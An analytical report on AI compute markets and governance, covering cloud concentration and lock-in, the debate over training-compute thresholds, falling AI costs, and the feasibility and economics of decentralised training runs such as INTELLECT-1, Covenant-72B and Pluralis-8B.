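Supporters can reasonably say that the scheme creates new suppliers. A start-up that cannot get chips from Amazon or Microsoft will have other clouds to turn to, and their owners will want its business. Critics can point out that Nvidia decides which clouds to support, which gives it an indirect say in who gets served. A cloud whose loans depend on Nvidia may also hesitate to buy chips from AMD, and Nvidia now earns more when rents are high. Nvidia says the business model "accelerates adoption of NVIDIA platforms".

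The announcement directs companies that want capacity to Sharon AI and Firmus, and nothing in it suggests that Nvidia will vet individual customers. Nvidia's influence would come from choosing the cloud providers. Nvidia also takes on risk, because in a slump it could lose chip sales and its share of rents just as lenders called on its support.

### How much competition remains

Specialised clouds are already serious suppliers. CoreWeave rents chips to OpenAI and Meta, and Microsoft leases capacity from such companies to rent to its own customers. But they have not reduced the hyperscalers' lead. Epoch AI's figures imply that the share of the world's AI compute held by everyone outside the top five, including Chinese companies and xAI, fell from 37% in early 2024 to 29% at the end of 2025. Some specialised clouds may have grown quickly, but the top five added chips faster than the rest of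 the world combined.

The largest cloud providers do compete with one another. AWS told the CMA that its share had fallen substantially since 2006 and that its rivals were growing faster, and the CMA agreed that AWS had lost share in infrastructure since 2020. Much of that share went to Microsoft rather than to smaller providers such as Civo.

Using several clouds is a good defence for developers that can manage it. OpenAI and Anthropic both use several, and each is such a large customer that suppliers have strong reasons to offer it good terms. The CMA found that using several clouds is uncommon among small and medium-sized customers, and even large customers usually spend most of their money with one provider. The companies that credits are meant to help are therefore the least likely to have this protection.

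The best argument for the partnerships is that they funded competition in AI models. Epoch AI judges Google's and Meta's internal labs to be much more advanced than Microsoft's and Amazon's. OpenAI and Anthropic might have struggled to challenge Google and Meta without about $24 billion from cloud companies. But the same money may have removed a competitor, since executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a partner.

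### Telling lock-in from ordinary custom

A switching rate below 1% could mean that customers are trapped or that they are satisfied. To tell which, a researcher would need to know what customers do when leaving becomes cheaper or staying becomes more expensive.

A regulator could test whether credits lock start-ups in by comparing those that narrowly met a provider's eligibility rules with those that narrowly missed out. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and those that received credits are much more likely to be with that provider four years later, paying more than it charges new customers, the credits probably locked them in. If they stay but pay about the same as other customers, they may simply like the service. Providers hold the data, and the regulator could require them to hand it over.

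The UK's changes to egress fees offer another test. A clear rise in switching after March 2026 would mean that the fees had been holding customers back. No rise would be harder to interpret, because customers would still have to pay to rewrite their software. That cost is also likely to fall, since the CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of moving between clouds at least somewhat. If moving becomes cheap and customers still stay, the argument that they are locked in will be much weaker.

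The most useful evidence of whether the partnerships lock developers in is where a developer places its next big contract once it is free to choose. OpenAI went to Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, which is evidence against lock-in for a customer that every supplier wants. For Nvidia's scheme, the equivalent test is whether the clouds it supports ever install another company's chips.

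## The case for and against overseeing AI through computing power

The concentration of chips in a few companies worries competition regulators, but it could make AI easier to oversee. If a few firms make, own and rent out most advanced chips, a government that wants to know who is training large models only has to ask those firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument at length. Critics reply that the amount of compute used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do, and becomes less reliable each year as methods improve.

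### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute:

- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a site with enough electricity and cooling for them.
- It is excludable, because chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to hand over. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it.
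- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth.
- A few firms control the supply. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same properties.

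| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements. The detectability rating has held up well for large sites. Epoch AI, which has no official powers, has been able to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis. But the size of a site does not show what its owner is training there. Supply is also less concentrated at the design stage than it looked in 2024, when Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at over 90%. That share leaves out Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates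 make up nearly a fifth of all AI compute sold since 2022.

A government could instead regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues expect such rules but doubt that they will be enough. One copy of a model runs on little hardware, so nobody can find every copy, and thieves may steal a model's parameters even if its developer never released them. If a model helps someone design a pathogen, the design can spread far beyond the computer that produced it. To act earlier, a government has to track the development of models, and chips are the easiest input to track.

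### Seeing, steering and enforcing

The first use of compute in oversight is to find out who is developing which AI systems. Governments can estimate this from public information about data centres, require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, or keep an international register of chips.

The second is to steer access. A government can give chips to researchers who could not afford them, or deny chips to a rival state. The third is to enforce rules, though most ideas for doing this are still speculative. One is a chip that can form fast links with only a small number of others, so that nobody could connect enough of them for a very large run. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that no such chip existed. Another is a cryptographic lock that blocks large runs unless several parties approve, much like the locks on some nuclear weapons.

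Subsidising and restricting AI development both depend on deciding who gets chips. If a public body gives 2,000 of its 10,000 chips to climate scientists, other applicants can't use those 2,000. Heim and colleagues suggest that a government could buy a large reserve of compute, then release chips to speed up AI progress overall or hold them back to slow it down. A programme that widens access therefore gives its operator the means to narrow it later. The operator could set a mild condition, such as requiring users to publish their results, but it could also restrict what their models may output.

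Heim and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword" because officials could abuse their control of chips, large companies could capture the regulator, and closer monitoring could expose trade secrets or personal data. They propose exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the rules regularly and allowing appeals to the courts. They also disclose that several of the full study's 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and describe suspicion of bias as healthy.

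### Compute as a proxy for danger

Most of the dispute is about compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that runs of these sizes cost about $7 million and $70 million. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, the same runs would cost about twice as much.

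The case for a compute threshold depends on three correlations. More training compute usually lowers a model's loss, the measure of its prediction errors. Models with a lower loss are usually more capable, and more capable models usually pose more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each correlation is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is too crude a proxy for this purpose, and calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Better data, better training methods and new model designs all produce more ability from the same compute. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many parameters.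 Policy writer Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* in late 2024 that models with eight billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key tests 18 months after its launch, although GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion.

These comparisons exaggerate the problem because they compare parameters, while thresholds are set in FLOP. Developers often train small models on a great deal of text. Qwen3-8B has less than a two-hundredth of GPT-4's reported parameters but took about a twelfth of the compute to train. A twelvefold reduction is still enough to move a model from above the EU's threshold to well below it.

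Hooker also points out that the policies did not justify their thresholds or define precisely how to count compute. For example, if a developer trains several models separately and averages them, it is unclear whether to count one model's compute or the total. The US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One model had already used six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

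Ball adds that a threshold works less well over time whether the government keeps it fixed or raises it. As compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers ever smaller companies. Raising it to spare them would exempt models that, because of better methods, are as capable as those it used to cover. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If rental prices fall to match, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 will cost about $10 million five years later, even with no improvement in algorithms.

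When Hooker was writing, no deployed model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so the US threshold could seem to have no practical effect. GPT-6 Astra's training has since used an estimated nine times that amount. The number of models a regulator must deal with is now likely to be the more pressing problem. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶.

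Thresholds may also change how developers behave. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that they give companies another reason to find ways to use less compute. A developer could also split a run between data centres, so no single provider sees enough to trigger a check on its customer. Ball was unsure whether this would ever work at scale. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz replied in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only around a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a leading model, even across many sites.

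### Abilities that a training count misses

Further training after pre-training makes a model more capable with little extra compute. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can have the same effect as increasing training compute 5-fold to 20-fold. A model pre-trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could then perform like one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

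Distillation can save even more computing power. A developer has a large "teacher" model write examples and trains a small "student" model on them. The student gains some of the teacher's ability, but its own training run may be far below any threshold.

A count of training compute leaves out the compute used at inference. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. If a user has it make 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each and keeps the best, answering the same question takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The extra work takes one H100 six minutes at 40% utilisation and costs around 20 cents. It may greatly improve the answer without changing the model's training compute.

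Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), warns that extra inference could make a model below a compute threshold as powerful as those above it. He doubts, however, that a model at GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute without much more research. Counting inference toward the threshold would not be simple, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. The same model could be under the threshold for a customer who asks quick questions and over it for one who runs it for days.

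Large-scale inference still needs chips, which a government could monitor separately, though there will be a lot to monitor. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler's main reply is that governments should use a threshold as an "initial filter" to pick out the models that deserve a closer look and leave the rest alone, and that critics judge it by the wrong purpose. The developer of a model above the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous capabilities, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. If a large model turned out to be harmless, the regulator could lift any precautions it had imposed at the start.

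Other regulators also start with a simple number. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is a reasonable first test for which platforms to examine, though it doesn't show that a platform is harmful.

Compute suits this first step because a developer can estimate it from the planned number of parameters and tokens before training begins, when there is no model whose capabilities could be tested. A cloud company can also check the figure without seeing the developer's code or data. Small developers are mostly exempt because they cannot afford large runs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have distinct functions, so none can replace the others.

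Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pre-training. Fine-tuning adds little to the total, and a regulator that included it would have to recount every time someone adapted a model. A government can still allow for later improvements by setting the threshold lower. If it is worried about what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations can do, and later improvements are worth up to a 20-fold increase in compute, it could set the threshold at 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Counting only pre-training is harder to justify if reinforcement learning becomes a large part of the total, as Transformer suggested it might.

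The filter argument answers the complaint that compute does not measure danger, but a filter still misses dangerous models below the threshold. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Heim and colleagues accept that compute is the wrong tool for specialised models like this, because a threshold low enough to include the dangerous ones would also cover many harmless ones. The evidence for thresholds is stronger for general-purpose models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

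Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload under control, but developers could not be sure in advance whether they were covered. As models grew, it would also exempt ones with capabilities that had drawn scrutiny the year before. An index would be closer to what governments care about, but any part that relied on test results could not be calculated until the model was finished.

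### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Both sides agree that a given capability takes less compute each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what follows from this. They write a model's performance *p* as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve f_h, and better algorithms improve f_a.

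These improvements lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). They also let developers get more performance from a given budget, which helps the largest spenders too (the performance effect).

Suppose a model with some new capability costs $1 billion to train and training efficiency improves fourfold a year. A company with $65 million can train an equivalent model after two years, and a group with $1 million can do so after five. By then, the original developer, with the same $1 billion budget, can train a model that would have cost about $1 trillion at the start, so it is still five years ahead of the small group.

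In practice the largest developers also keep raising their budgets. The cost of training leading models has been growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, which would lengthen their lead. They also keep many of their algorithms secret. Pilz and colleagues conclude that new dangerous capabilities will probably appear first among the largest spenders, and that overseeing these companies can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Before others catch up, a government could have software companies use the leading models to find and fix security flaws that weaker models might later exploit. Defence may be much harder in biology, even with a better model.

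A lead over other developers matters less once performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending barely improved them after that. A lead also matters less if a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level of performance. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it hardly matters that another company has a better one.

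Smaller developers can also skip the cost of training by downloading an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the leading models on several measures. On that evidence, governments may have much less time to prepare than the five years in the example.

### The falling price of use

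Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It found that this cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost around 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

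This is the price of using a model, so it shows that more people can afford a given capability, not that more people can create it. Both models in the science example come from OpenAI, a very large developer. While customers reach a capability through OpenAI's service, OpenAI can monitor them and cut them off, and a government can regulate OpenAI, but nobody has that control with an open-weight model.

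Pilz and colleagues' examples suggest that training costs have fallen more slowly. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 training cost, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. There are only two examples, and both are old, but they are a better guide to the access effect than the 13-fold figure.

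Even the price of use depends heavily on how it is measured. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price of each token. Zhu's index tracks prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score. The cheapest model is more relevant to oversight because someone who wants a dangerous capability needs only one affordable source.

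Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest at first, dropping 75-fold a year when that level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, their use will spread fastest just when governments most need time to prepare.

### What each side has to show

Supporters of thresholds have to show that dangerous capabilities appear first in models above the threshold, and that models below it take long enough to catch up for governments to prepare. A public safety institute could measure this by recording the training compute of every important new model and giving them all the same tests, for example of skill at breaking into computer systems. If models above the threshold reach a dangerous level two years before any model below it, governments have that long to get vulnerable software fixed. If the gap is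 three months, the threshold is useful for little more than identifying which companies to contact.

Supporters already accept that small models keep improving, so critics need stronger evidence than that. The most damaging evidence would be a general-purpose model trained below the threshold that had a dangerous capability before any model above it did. A small model that quickly caught up with larger ones without using their parameters or answers would also be strong evidence, because it would mean that regulating the largest developers could not slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

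Critics who want a different filter need one that regulators can apply before training starts and that developers can't easily cheat. Ball would rather governments built institutions that can cope with AI they don't control. That approach has to work even for capabilities such as pathogen design, where a defence could take much longer to develop than the attack.

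## Whether scattered computers can train large models together

Governments can find large training runs partly because those runs have needed thousands of chips with fast links between them. If ordinary machines could train large models over the internet, small groups would have another way to do so, and regulators would have no single site to look for. Several groups have trained models with billions of parameters this way. Their largest completed run used roughly 1/2,000 of the estimated compute behind GPT-6 Astra.

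### Why training needs fast links

Data parallelism depends on fast links because the groups of chips have to average their changes to the model after every step. Chips in one server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in one data centre exchange tens, according to *Agora*, Pluralis's account of its 2026 training run. A home connection of 200 megabits a second carries 0.025 gigabytes a second.

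Epoch AI gives 60 megabits a second as a typical upload speed for consumers. At that speed, a machine training a model with ten billion parameters takes 89 minutes to send one set of changes in 32-bit numbers (3.2 × 10¹¹ bits). It must then receive the averaged result, which takes as long again if the download is no faster. Training on one trillion tokens, at 8.4 million tokens a step, takes about 119,000 steps.

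The machines can save most of this time by training alone for 100 steps between exchanges and by sending each number in 8 bits.

| | Exchange after every step, 32 bits | Exchange after every 100 steps, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent each time | 40 gigabytes | 10 gigabytes |
| Time to send | 89 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Time to send and receive | 178 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Number of exchanges | 119,000 | 1,190 |
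| Total time spent on exchanges | 40 years | 37 days |

Total communication falls 400-fold. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which also has ten billion parameters, used the same two methods in 2024. This calculation covers only communication. Each machine also needs enough memory to hold and train the whole model, which rules out most home computers.

### Training alone and synchronising rarely

The method behind the 100-step saving is DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023. It repeats four steps:

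1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from the shared starting point.
4. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the shared model.

The DiLoCo paper found only a small loss of quality when sites trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges. The loss grows with the number of sites, because copies of the model that train separately drift in different directions, and averaging them cancels some of what they learned. Later work cited by Epoch AI found that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5.

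If every further eightfold increase in the number of sites multiplied the compute needed by the same factor, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a centralised run. This estimate is a long extrapolation from tests with eight sites, but it suggests that DiLoCo suits a few large sites much better than thousands of small ones.

### Communicating while the chips work

Under plain DiLoCo, the chips stop training during each exchange. In INTELLECT-1, they trained for about 38 minutes and then waited about 8, so they spent 82% of the time training. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into groups and synchronises one group at a time while training continues. When it also sends the data as 4-bit numbers, it needs about one-hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

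Epoch AI estimates that hiding INTELLECT-1's waiting time in this way would have allowed a model about twice as large over the same connections. The gain is smaller than the ratio of 38 minutes to 8 suggests because a larger model would normally get more chips, which would finish each stretch of training sooner and leave less time in which to hide the exchange.

The drawback is that the average is out of date when it arrives. Suppose a parameter stood at 1.00 on one machine when the exchange began, the average across machines was 1.10, and the machine has since moved the parameter to 1.03. Replacing 1.03 with 1.10 would discard the machine's own change of 0.03. Pluralis's software instead adds the difference between the average and the old value, 0.10, to 1.03, which gives 1.13.

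### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also send less in each exchange. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, and sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both discard information, so developers often use error feedback, where each machine records what it left out and adds it to the next update.

Suppose a machine sends only changes of at least 1, and one parameter needs a change of 0.3 every round. Without error feedback, the machine would never send it. Error feedback adds each round's change to a record of unsent changes. If that record fades by 5% a round, the total grows from 0.30 to 0.59, 0.86 and then 1.11, so the machine sends it in the fourth round.

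Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that the company Covenant AI presented in March 2026, used a strong form of this method called SparseLoCo. It divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072

The update is therefore 146 times smaller, and the machines send it only once every 30 steps. *Covenant-72B* reports 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of training, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time training, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

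The connection speeds in the report are hard to reconcile with those 70 seconds. It gives limits of 110 megabits a second for uploads and 500 for downloads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, and each machine then has to download everyone else's. The times make sense if the limits were in mega*bytes*, which are eight times larger, but then contributors needed connections of several gigabits a second, far faster than most homes have.

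The loss of quality from compression is hard to isolate because projects also differ in their data. INTELLECT-1, which used only 8-bit numbers and infrequent synchronisation, scored about the same on Epoch AI's measure of general capability as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. This suggests that the loss was modest. Developers have tested stronger forms of compression less, especially in combination.

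### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo need a full copy of the model at every site. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next machine, so a consumer GPU can help train a model far too large for its memory. SWARM, a method from 2023, makes this possible on unreliable machines by giving several machines the same layers, so that if one fails, another can take over its work.

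Larger models make it easier to train across scattered computers. When a model's layers become twice as wide, the data passing between machines doubles, but the arithmetic inside each machine quadruples. The machines therefore have more time to send each result.

Even so, the results are large. In Pluralis-8B, each text of 4,096 tokens produced 5,120 numbers per token, or 671 megabits in total, at each boundary between machines. Sending that over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes 3.4 seconds, while the typical machine needed about 0.28 seconds for its arithmetic. Pluralis therefore built the model so that the 5,120 numbers could vary in only about 51 independent directions. A machine sends 51 numbers per token and the next one reconstructs all 5,120 exactly, which cuts the transfer to about 0.03 seconds before network delays.

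This restriction reduces the model's trainable parameters from about 12 billion to 8.6 billion. Pluralis found no harm to training in smaller experiments.

Machines that hold the same layers also have to keep their copies similar. Every 20 steps, they averaged a different 5% of their parameters in the background, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

The run processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically perform. That is 63% of the rate for a model of similar size on a cluster of H100s. According to *Agora*, the machines that held the middle layers ran at about 20% of their peak speed. Most of these machines belonged to contributors, and some belonged to Pluralis. The machines that held the first and last layers all belonged to Pluralis and ran at 36% to 39% of their peak speed.

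### Generating answers far away

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across scattered computers, because much of the work is generating answers. A remote machine needs a recent copy of the model, but it sends back only text. An answer of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which takes less than a hundredth of a second to send at 60 megabits a second. But downloading a model of 32 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, takes 17 minutes at 500 megabits a second.

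Machines can keep working during the download if they use a slightly old model, often two to five updates behind. The central training machines then train on answers that the current model might not have given, and they have to repeat some calculations with the latest parameters.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which collected answers from more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an existing model. The project discarded any group of answers that all received the same score, because it gave the model nothing to learn from. This shifted even more work to the remote machines, which did four times as much computation as the training machines.

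INTELLECT-2 is good evidence that scattered machines can help with post-training, but it does not show that they could have produced QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

### Three pre-training runs

Pre-training is the harder test, and the three runs below did it on different hardware. The compute figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B come from the 6ND rule. Pluralis measured its total, which is somewhat higher than the rule would give, probably in part because its machines repeated some calculations to save memory.

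| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2024 | 2026 | 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 500 billion |
| Compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Contributors at once | Up to 14 machines | About 24 on average, with at most 20 counted in a round | About 60 machines |
| Typical contribution | 8 H100s | 8 or more B200s | 1 consumer or workstation GPU |
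| Who could join | Approved participants | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone who met the entry rules, while there was room |

Anyone could contribute to Covenant-72B without approval, but almost no individual can afford a server with eight B200s, Nvidia chips much faster than the H100. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, and on average about 17 had their work counted in each round.

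Each of them processed about 11.8 million tokens a round. At that rate, the run would have needed about 5,500 rounds, or 80 days.

Pluralis set lower requirements: a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit download speed and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. It excluded most data-centre chips to show that the system could work without them. Even so, half of the contributors' machines had more than 500 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer, which suggests that many were servers.

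Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days. A newcomer had to follow the run for 500 steps, about seven hours, before its work counted. When many machines left at once about two thirds of the way through, training got slightly worse and then recovered without help.

Pluralis also supplied much of the hardware. It ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 steps alone, then kept 44 of its own machines in the run alongside the 60 or so contributors. If its machines handling the middle of the model were as fast as those handling the ends, it provided about 56% of the pooled computing power. Only its machines did the averaging, and one central service controlled who could join. *Agora* acknowledges that the run "was not decentralized" in the strict sense.

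### How good the models are

*Covenant-72B* compares the model with earlier decentralised models and with three trained in data centres: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and two of Meta's Llama 2 models. The scores below are percentages of correct answers. ARC-Challenge tests school science, HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending to a passage, and MMLU covers exam questions in many subjects. The compute figures again come from the 6ND rule.

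| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (10B) | Internet | 6.0 × 10²² | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 45.1 | 76.2 | 41.7 |
| Psyche Consilience (40B) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| K2 (65B) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
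| Llama 2 (70B) | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute. This is a big improvement on Psyche Consilience, whose MMLU score is no better than guessing among four options. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data now lets models reach the same scores with less compute. Covenant AI itself says the comparison is not fully controlled. The result shows that training over the internet need not ruin a model of this size, but not how much the method reduced the model's quality.

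The results were more mixed after further training for conversation. Covenant-72B scored 26.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 19.1% for K2 and 10.7% for Llama 2 70B. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, K2 scored 79.0% and Covenant-72B scored 63.9%.

In a more controlled comparison, Pluralis trained a second copy of the model on a dedicated cluster, with the same compressed design and partial averaging. This copy's training loss was slightly lower over the 27,000 steps it ran for. The difference measures the effect of unreliable machines and connections, but not any harm from the compressed design, which both copies used.

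Neither run saved much money. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, renting the compute would cost about $0.7 million for Covenant-72B and around $40,000 for Pluralis-8B. A group that only wanted a model of either size could have rented a cluster, so the runs are more valuable as tests of whether strangers can train a model together.

### Trust and payment

An open run has to deal with contributors who send faulty updates, copy other people's work or try to sabotage the model. Covenant AI checked updates with Gauntlet, a system that runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing power. A validator (a program that checks submissions) tests some of the updates by measuring how much each one improves the model's predictions.

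Gauntlet also checks whether a contributor's update improves the model more on the data assigned to that contributor than on other data, as honest training should. A contributor who copied another contributor's update would not show this pattern and could receive a negative score. Gauntlet scales down unusually large updates so that no contributor can dominate the average.

These checks waste some work. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and the system used updates from 16.9, partly because it kept spare contributors ready to replace any who left. If the others had all done their share of training, about 31% of the work went unused. The 94.5% figure for time spent training does not include this loss.

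Pluralis relies more on checking machines before they join. Its admission service tests a machine's hardware and connection, verifies that it runs unmodified software and issues a digital pass that expires. Other machines work only with those that have a valid pass, so Pluralis can remove a contributor by declining to renew it. This is a practical defence, but contributors have to trust Pluralis.

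Paying contributors is a separate problem. Covenant AI published its model's parameters for anyone to use, which makes it hard to repay contributors by charging for access. Pluralis wants contributors to share the income from a model, which is possible only if none of them can take a copy and offer it elsewhere. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes how a project might prevent such copying.

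Splitting the model does not by itself prevent copying, because an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had copied every part. If each attempt gave the attacker a one-in-ten chance of seeing any particular part of a seven-part model, it would probably have all seven after about 30 attempts.

The proposed defence is to change the model's parts from time to time. One machine multiplies its output by a random matrix, and the next machine multiplies its input by the inverse. The two changes cancel, so the model behaves as before, but parts copied at different times no longer fit together. Long and colleagues found that the defence added 1.6% to training time. Repairing a model assembled from mismatched parts took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train one from scratch.

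The tests used models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, and the method assumes that no attacker controls a large share of the machines. It also protects the model only from outsiders. In the Pluralis-8B run, Pluralis's own machines held every part of the model between them and saved copies during training, so the company could have assembled the whole model. Contributors who expect a share of the income would need some assurance that the company would not do this.

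### How far decentralised runs could grow

The largest decentralised runs in Epoch AI's December 2025 survey had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the compute used in such runs kept growing 20-fold a year, and that used for leading models grew about fivefold, the thousandfold gap between them would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, because someone would have to supply the chips. It used two earlier projects to estimate how many machines a decentralised network might attract.

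- If volunteers supplied as much computing power as Folding@home had at its peak, 100 days of training would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4. This assumes that the machines could train a model as efficiently as they simulated proteins.
- If people invested as much as they have in Bitcoin mining, about $30 billion, the money would pay for roughly a one-gigawatt site, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

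On this basis, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last for three to six years. By its own numbers, that period would be shorter. If runs grew 20-fold a year, they would be 50 times larger after 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger after 2.8 years, so they would reach even the higher ceiling before they caught up.

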